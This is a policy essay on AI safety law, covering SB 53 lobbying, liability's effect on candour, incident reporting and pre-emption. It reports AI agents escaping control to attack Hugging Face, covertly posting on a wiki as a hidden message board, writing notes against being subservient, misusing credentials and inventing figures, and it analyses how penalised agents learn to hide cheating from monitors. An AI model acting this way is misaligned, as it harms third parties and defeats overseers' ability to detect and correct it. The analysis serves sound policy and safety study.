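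The restaurant comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Sacks's warning applies much better to a licensing agency than to SB 53, which doesn't require developers to wait for approval.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back SB 53 in 2025, according to The Decoder. Some trade groups whose members include large technology companies opposed the bill or demanded changes. If the bill had clearly favoured large developers, more of them would likely have supported it.

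The concessions the industry won also look more like weaker regulation than a barrier to newcomers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped independent audits, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The first two changes made the law easier on large companies, the third spared medium-sized ones, and none made it harder to start an AI company.

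### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI (2025) warned California Governor Gavin Newsom against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the state environmental law that critics blame for slowing housing construction. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote.

A year later, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law.

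Such monitoring can be expensive. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" by imposing similar costs on smaller developers, but that the protections might also be necessary.

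The new duties would protect large companies from start-ups only if California applied them to more companies. If the state kept its $500 million threshold, the proposal would raise costs for Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but not for a start-up with 20 employees. OpenAI could still gain from what economists call raising rivals' costs, because it had already begun paying for better monitoring and a new law would make its main rivals pay too.

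That benefit would exist even if monitoring did nothing for safety, so the payoff test from the first section cannot rule out self-interest as the motive for the request. But the same benefit is a legitimate reason to have a law. A developer that monitors its models carefully loses time to one that does not, and may cut back on monitoring unless every developer has the same duty. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, saying that without the law developers might "dial back" their safety programmes to compete.

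OpenAI widened its support in September, when Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it. He said that federal rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups, and warned against "entrenching incumbents".

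### What lobbying can prove

A company might support a safety law because it expects the law to hurt rivals, already complies, wants good publicity, or thinks the danger is real. All four reasons could apply to OpenAI in August 2026, so its support is weak evidence for any one of them. Its earlier opposition is also weak evidence of its motives, since a company might fight a bill because the bill is harmful or because it would work.

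The American toy industry shows how a sincere safety campaign against a real danger can still produce a law that unfairly favours a large company. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Large toymakers then backed mandatory testing, and Congress required independent laboratories to do it. Regulators later let Mattel use its own laboratories if it protected them from company pressure, while small workshops had to pay outside ones. Congress gave the workshops some relief only in 2011.

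A company's specific requests are better evidence of its motives than its general support or opposition. Anthropic's proposal to exempt smaller developers counts against the claim that it wanted to crush start-ups, though it may still have wanted to slow OpenAI. The trade groups' objection to SB 53 is more ambiguous. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted the law to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, pointing out that small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models. This was a good safety argument, which Newsom's expert group had also made. But removing the revenue threshold would also bring back the 16% burden in the table, which would benefit several of the groups' largest members.

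Companies will have another chance to comment on the threshold during California's first annual review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027. A developer that asks the state to lower the threshold should have to explain which dangerous models the current law does not cover.

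## Effects on candour, and legal rules that limit misuse

A developer that fears lawsuits can protect itself by learning less about its models or by writing less down. It might skip a test whose result could look bad in court, or have its lawyers commission the test in the hope of keeping the result privileged. It might replace a specific finding, such as "the monitor missed 31% of sabotage attempts" (an invented figure), with "monitoring has limitations". It can also redact heavily. SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions, but readers who can't see the redacted text have trouble judging whether it contains a trade secret or something embarrassing.

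These precautions might hinder some weak lawsuits, but they would also make safety work worse, because engineers who never receive the 31% figure are unlikely to fix the monitor.

A company can be liable for a risk it did not know about, because courts often ask what a careful company should have known. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, so the state treats missing a warning as a failure too. But the failure is much easier to prove when somebody wrote the warning down and the company ignored it.

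Nobody has measured how often AI developers avoid tests or written findings for this reason. The closest evidence comes from companies that hackers have attacked.

### Investigations that end without a report

When hackers break into a company's systems, the company normally hires investigators to find out how they got in. Its lawyers often do the hiring, because attorney-client privilege may then keep the findings out of a later lawsuit. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to people suing over a breach, and lawyers became less confident that privilege would protect such reports.

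*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of cases produced a report before the Capital One ruling and fewer than a quarter did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

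Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. Suppose investigators propose nine fixes and the company makes three. If a later attack exploits a gap that one of the other six would have closed, the list proves that the company ignored expert advice. But without the list, the people who run the network may not learn what to fix. Lawyers also routinely refused to give written findings to insurers and regulators.

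Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Some lawyers did ask for a report when a client had to satisfy a demanding regulator. This exception matters for frontier developers because state laws require them to summarise their risk assessments in writing. A large developer therefore cannot tell California that it has no document, but it could still leave its staff's recommendations out of the document, and perhaps not write them down at all.

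### A model of penalties and concealment

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows with a mathematical model how punishment can lead to concealment. The model concerns penalties that developers apply to AI systems in training, so it is only an analogy for legal penalties on companies.

In the model, an AI agent faces a series of tasks, some of them impossible. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and hide it, or report that the task cannot be done. Solving a task or cheating earns a reward of 1. The developer then penalises cheating by withholding the reward whenever a monitor catches it. Training makes the agent repeat whatever earns the most reward.

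Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating. Suppose also that cheating costs the agent 0.05 in effort and hiding it costs another 0.10. (These figures are invented.) After the penalty, the average payoffs are

open cheating: 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05

hidden cheating: 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.65.

Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, so hidden cheating gradually replaces open cheating. The monitor raises fewer alarms, and the developer may conclude that the penalty worked. In general, hiding beats open cheating if

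*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*,

where *d*ₒ and *d*ₖ are the chances of catching open and hidden cheating and *c* is the cost of hiding. To eliminate cheating on impossible tasks in this example, the monitor would have to catch hidden cheating more than 85% of the time.

The penalty works much better on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, where honest effort can earn more reward than hidden cheating. Adding a fine to the lost reward gives the agent even more reason to hide its cheating. In the example, the fine would have to exceed 3.25 times the reward before hidden cheating stopped being worthwhile, assuming the monitor never accused an honest agent.

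Hochberg found two better responses. A developer can repair the flaw that lets cheating earn a reward, or reward the agent for admitting that a task is impossible. In the example, the reward for an honest report would have to exceed 0.65, and the developer would have to check some reports so that the agent did not give up on solvable tasks.

The model assumes fixed detection rates and an agent that settles on whatever earns the most. Hochberg also examined 266 published training runs from a separate experiment, and these did not show that penalties increased concealment. Large gaps between passing a visible test and passing all the tests appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 runs with the highest penalty.

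In law, a bad result that a company publishes corresponds to open cheating, and one it buries corresponds to hidden cheating. Companies differ from the agent in the model because employees can leak, investigators can demand old emails, and executives can go to prison for destroying evidence. But the main incentive is the same. If officials mostly punish the failures that companies report and rarely find the rest, a company risks more by reporting a failure than by staying silent.

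OpenAI has had to choose between using its misalignment monitors to correct a model and keeping those monitors useful. When a monitor flags something in training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged, because a penalty might make the model hide the behaviour.

### Vagueness that lawsuits do not explain

Companies are also vague when nobody is threatening to sue. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms in which companies described AI products they wanted to sell to American local governments. Each form had 23 open questions, and many answers were too general to use. One company claimed "high accuracy" without explaining how it had measured accuracy.

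In interviews, sellers worried mainly that competitors could obtain the forms through public-records laws. Limiting lawsuits would do little to reassure a seller whose main worry is that a rival will read its methods. One official said that a company had answered more fully because it knew the questions were not a trap.

Business pressure can also lead companies to hide risks. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe how this pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new system in the 737 MAX. They also warn about technology companies where nobody wants to deliver bad news. A manager who wants to launch on time has a reason to avoid a test that might reveal problems, even if the company is immune from lawsuits.

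A company may also gain little from being frank. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks, and that companies that acknowledge them get little credit and may attract criticism. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that 43% of the companies it studied named AI as a material risk in their annual reports, often in boilerplate language. It suggested that fear of liability might discourage companies from admitting technical limits, but it did not test that explanation.

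Frontier developers have a further reason to avoid publishing numerical risk estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that SB 53 requires risk assessments without specifying a method, and that experts do not agree on one. A developer that writes "low" instead of publishing a 2% estimate avoids giving critics something to attack.

### Reasons to expect more candour

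SB 53's penalties for misleading statements make lying riskier for companies. On their own, these penalties would encourage companies to say less, so a legal duty to address particular topics is also needed to make silence riskier. Without the penalties, companies could meet that duty with false statements.

Hiding a finding also requires everyone who knows about it to stay quiet. SB 53 protects safety employees who report dangers, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists AI safety concerns and retaliation among the things staff can report. A company that expects a leak may prefer to publish the finding first so that it can provide the context.

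Outside evaluators give companies another way to share bad news. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents that Anthropic described in its system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared on condition of anonymity. METR warns that much worse incidents may be missing because companies did not report or notice them.

There is some evidence from medicine that admitting mistakes does not always bring more lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault, new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits (Kachalia et al., 2010). Other causes may have contributed, since malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. A company that admitted a fault without offering compensation might also do much worse.

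Lawsuits can produce safety information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled records of finished malpractice cases. Doctors used the data to develop better practices, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. The data would not have existed if a rule had blocked those cases.

### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports both views. After the Hugging Face break-in, it published a blog post about what had happened. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defined the incident partly by reference to that post and quoted from it in its demands, including a passage about models that had used publicly exposed credentials. A lawyer could reasonably have told OpenAI that a less detailed post would have led to fewer demands.

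Alabama also demanded the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Investigators need witnesses, but some employees may hesitate to complain in writing if their names could end up in a government file.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was keeping another incident quiet. Its agents had spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki as a private message board, making more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks when researchers exposed the activity in September, and that it said the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) reported that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that one of them said it had refused to answer.

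This looks like the concealment that critics of liability predict, although embarrassment could explain it equally well. No law clearly required OpenAI to publish. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European Code sets reporting deadlines of 5 and 15 days for some serious incidents, but that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit those categories. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to officials, not to the public.

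But OpenAI kept publishing as the legal pressure grew. In late August, OpenAI and two outside research groups published technical reports on the Hugging Face attack (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 September, OpenAI released a framework for disclosing misbehaviour, along with six new cases, and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

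The new reports were unflattering. In one case, a model in training left notes 27 times telling itself not to be subservient to people. In another, a model used exposed credentials without permission and invented financial figures it had failed to find. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI was still revealing incidents when California served its subpoena about two weeks later.

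The threat of lawsuits did not stop OpenAI from publishing, and the exposure of the wiki incident seems to have made it publish more. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI chooses what to include. By the time California sued in November, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control it had reported to the state. California also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Even so, a subpoena produced a much higher count than voluntary disclosure had.

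### Who may sue, and who may read the reports

The simplest protection against nuisance suits is to let only officials enforce the disclosure law, as New York and Illinois do. Private plaintiffs then can't file weak claims under the law and wait for a settlement. But the results depend heavily on the official. New York City did almost nothing to enforce its rules on hiring audits, while Texas won $1.4 billion in a biometric case.

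An injured person cannot force that official to act. The frontier laws reduce this drawback by leaving negligence and other older claims in place, but a plaintiff would quote a system card in those same claims. Official-only enforcement therefore does more to limit nuisance suits than to protect candour.

Confidential filing, which California already provides for incident reports, should reassure companies worried about competitors or publicity, but a plaintiff can still request the company's own copy.

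Confidentiality and protection from lawsuits do not guarantee that companies will share information. In 2015 Congress exempted the cyber-threat information that companies shared with the government from public-records requests, and shielded the companies from suits over sharing it. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general later found that the volume of information in the main sharing system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing.

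When incident reports are confidential, injured people may never learn that an earlier incident resembled theirs. A legislature can reduce this problem by making reports compulsory and publishing what officials learn from them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat enforcement, anonymity and what happens after a report as separate choices, so a law can require reports while keeping reporters anonymous. California's anonymised summaries, which start in 2027, are a modest version of this approach.

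### Good faith and time to fix mistakes

SB 53 already protects statements that were honest and reasonable. To use that protection, a developer has to show what its staff knew and why they believed the claim. This is easier for a company with thorough test records than for one whose lawyers discouraged staff from writing things down, so the defence gives companies a reason to keep records. Using it can also expose a company's private files, because a company that says it relied on legal advice normally gives up privilege over that advice.

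Under SB 53 the defence has little effect on injured people because it affects only a state penalty. If a legislature extended the defence to negligence claims, a person hurt by a developer's honest but careless mistake could have to bear the loss.

A cure period gives a company a fixed time to correct a violation before officials can seek a penalty. California's consumer privacy law originally allowed 30 days, and in 2021 the state reported that 75% of the companies it had notified had fixed the problem in time. Voters had decided in November 2020 to end the automatic right to a cure from 2023. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 allows 60 days.

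SB 53 has no cure period. One would work well for missing documents. OpenAI, for example, could publish its missing risk tiers within 60 days if it had assigned them. A cure period would not help if a developer had skipped a safeguard and an agent had then escaped. Developers could also use the 60 days to withhold an awkward result at launch until the next model was ready, since OpenAI's recent models have come out about two months apart. A legislature could prevent that by allowing a cure only for a company's first omission, and never for a false statement or an incident.

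### Accident reports in aviation and medicine

A legislature can also protect candid reports by stopping plaintiffs from using them in court. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and federal law bars any part of its accident reports from lawsuits for damages. Under the Board's rules, this covers its conclusions about the probable cause but not its investigators' factual reports. A plaintiff can therefore use the investigators' measurements of the wreckage, but has to pay an expert to explain why the plane crashed.

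Airlines and manufacturers help the Board with its investigations, and might help less if courts used its conclusions to decide how much they owed. They still pay large sums after crashes. Flying has become far safer under this system, but it is impossible to say how much the court rule contributed, because engineering also improved and regulation is strict.

A separate system deals with near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

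The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and moved it to NASA the next year, because pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and it does not prevent lawsuits. Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

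Trout and colleagues recommend a similar anonymous database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Hochberg also wants developers to report near misses, what they changed, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the fix.

Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only about a dozen companies build frontier models, so a detailed account of an escaped agent could identify its developer even without the name. The database could combine similar cases or delay publication, but either would make the warnings less useful.

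American hospitals have stronger protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved safety organisation, and courts generally cannot make the hospital give that analysis to a patient's lawyer. The lawyer can still get the medical records. In 2017 Florida's supreme court refused to let hospitals use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep.

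In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a safety organisation and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. This shows that hospitals like the arrangement, but it is much weaker evidence that it saves lives. Under-reporting was a serious problem in medicine. A review from 2000 that Hochberg cites estimated that 50–96% of harmful events went unreported. The protection disadvantages the families of injured patients, because a hospital may have written a clear explanation of a death that the family can never use.

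A 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks contains a rule that would nearly suit AI. Plaintiffs cannot obtain the reports that the law requires, or use them in court, and neither can they obtain or use documents that a company created only to prepare those reports. Other records, such as the computer logs of the attack, get no new protection.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar bargain for cyber investigations. The findings would be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return the company would have to disclose specific technical evidence. If an AI agent escaped, a legislature could protect the developer's analysis of the cause and list of possible fixes, but require the developer to disclose the logs, the systems the agent reached and the relevant test results. The GPT-4o test score in the Raine case would remain available under such a rule.

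The plaintiff would lose the list of fixes, which could be the best proof that a developer knew how to prevent the next incident and chose not to. A judge could be allowed to lift the protection when there was good evidence of deliberate concealment, but that exception would have to be narrow, or engineers would go back to writing nothing down.

### Safe harbours for audited developers

A legislature could protect developers that pass an audit from some lawsuits. The closest working example is a 2018 Ohio law that lets a company defend itself against negligence and similar claims over a data breach by showing that it followed a recognised cybersecurity standard. Courts have rarely applied the law, so there is little evidence that it improves security. Connecticut's weaker 2021 law protects such companies only from punitive damages.

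In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed the RISE Act, which would have given AI developers a safe harbour when doctors, lawyers and other professionals used their products. To qualify, a developer had to publish a model card and the instructions governing the model's behaviour. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool might then have been able to sue only the doctor.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, focus more on protecting auditors. An auditor usually has far less money than the developer, and might refuse to examine a dangerous model for fear that the developer would sue over an honest but damaging report. Their proposed safe harbour would protect auditors who work in good faith under agreed rules, but not those who misuse confidential information. A victim should still be able to sue at least one of the two, the auditor or the developer.

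They are wary of shields for developers. They think the best case for one is deliberate misuse by a customer that the developer could not plausibly have prevented, even with the best available practices. A broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing".

Their description of auditing supports that caution. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible. A developer that won immunity today would therefore win it partly on information it had supplied. For now, a legislature would do better to let a jury treat a good audit as evidence of reasonable care.

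### When a regulator's approval blocks a lawsuit

Federal law can also block a claim completely through pre-emption, which means that it overrides conflicting state law, including the negligence rules that state courts apply. Three Supreme Court cases about medical products show that pre-emption depends heavily on what the regulator did.

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients alleged that a consultant had helped a bone screw manufacturer deceive the FDA by claiming that the screws were for arms and legs when the manufacturer meant to sell them for spines. The Supreme Court unanimously blocked the claim that the FDA had been defrauded. The Court reasoned that the FDA has its own powers to punish people who lie to it, and that private suits could upset the agency's judgment about when to use them. The justices also feared that companies would protect themselves by sending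 "a deluge of information that the Agency neither wants nor needs".

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside Charles Riegel's artery. The device had passed the FDA's most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that Riegel's estate could not argue that the design or label should have been safer than the FDA required, because Congress had expressly barred states from adding requirements for medical devices. Devices that go through a quicker review, averaging about 20 hours, generally do not get this protection.

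*Riegel* soon made it harder for injured patients to win compensation. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed lawsuits over a Medtronic wire that connected defibrillators to patients' hearts and could fracture, sometimes fatally. Medtronic paid $268 million in 2010 to settle thousands of claims, but it negotiated from a stronger position because the court had ruled in its favour.

Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug and it reached an artery. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the drug's label barred her suit. The Supreme Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA permission and had no clear evidence that the FDA would have objected. Congress had also passed no express bar on suits over prescription drugs like the one it passed for medical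 devices.

The state AI laws give developers nothing like the protection in *Riegel*. No official approves a framework or system card under these laws, and all three statutes preserve claims under other laws. A developer can also strengthen its safeguards at any time, much as Wyeth could strengthen its label. *Buckman* also does not help developers, because it protects the relationship between a company and a federal agency. A developer accused of lying in an incident report to California would have to argue that the legislature wanted only the Attorney General to punish the lie.

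### What federal pre-emption could change

President Trump can tell the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but he cannot cancel them by executive order. Congress can override them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The effect of any future federal law would depend on how much state law it displaced.

A narrow law could replace the states' disclosure rules with one federal set. Developers would write fewer overlapping documents, but an injured person could still sue for negligence and quote the documents required by the federal rules. Under a much broader law, modelled on the one in *Riegel*, once a regulator had approved a model, nobody could sue on the theory that its developer should have done more.

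Such protection is easier to defend after a serious review than after a brief check like the 20-hour device review, which would be a poor reason to take away an injured person's claim. At OpenAI's recent pace of release, about four full-time reviewers could together spend 1,200 hours on each model before the next one was released. But medical reviewers usually have clinical trials to read, and no comparable evidence exists on whether a new model will escape its controls.

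A law that expressly preserves ordinary lawsuits might still block some of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Federal law said that meeting safety standards did not excuse a company from other liability, but the Supreme Court still blocked her claim by five votes to four, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. If Congress similarly let AI developers choose their own safeguards, a developer could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for choosing one permitted safeguard over another.

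Pre-emption could also make safety documents more important in court. Under *Riegel*, patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. A person injured by an approved AI model would therefore search the approved safety plan for a promise the developer had broken. If the developer had lied to get the plan approved, *Buckman* might block a claim based on the lie, and the victim would depend on the regulator to discover and punish it.

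### Matching the rule to the misuse

The table lists each misuse with a rule meant to limit it. Some of the rules come from earlier parts of the record, including the 1995 securities reform and Illinois's limit on biometric damages.

| Misuse | Rule that addresses it | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a weak suit because discovery is expensive | Demand specific facts, and halt discovery until a judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss | Good claims whose only proof is in the company's files |
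| Suing over a gap in the paperwork that hurt nobody | Let only officials enforce the disclosure law, or require an actual injury | A private check when officials do nothing |
| Multiplying a fixed sum by millions of users | Cap damages for each omission | Some deterrence of very large companies |
| Settling for a few extra paragraphs and a lawyer's fee | Have a judge approve every fee, and only for important new information | Small improvements that nobody is paid to seek |
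| Demanding a penalty for an honest error | Good-faith defence, and a cure period for a first omission | A penalty for the first careless omission |
| Using a candid incident analysis to prove fault | Keep the analysis out of damages suits, but disclose the logs and test results | The developer's own explanation, and its list of fixes |
| Suing an auditor over an honest bad report | Safe harbour for auditors who follow agreed rules | Some claims against careless auditors |
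| Filing objections to hold up a rival's release | Short deadlines, with a delay only if officials find a possible danger | Time to investigate a complicated but correct objection |
| Seeking costly duties that weigh most on small rivals | Exempt developers below a revenue threshold | Oversight of a dangerous model from a small company |
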